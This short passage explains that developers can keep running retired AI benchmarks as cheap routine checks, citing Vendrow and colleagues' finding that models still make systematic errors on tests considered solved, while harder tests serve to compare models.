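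Developers can keep running a benchmark after it is retired from rankings. Vendrow and colleagues found that models made systematic errors on tests that researchers had considered solved, and those tests take few resources to run. A developer can keep one as a routine check and investigate any new mistake, while using a harder test to compare models.
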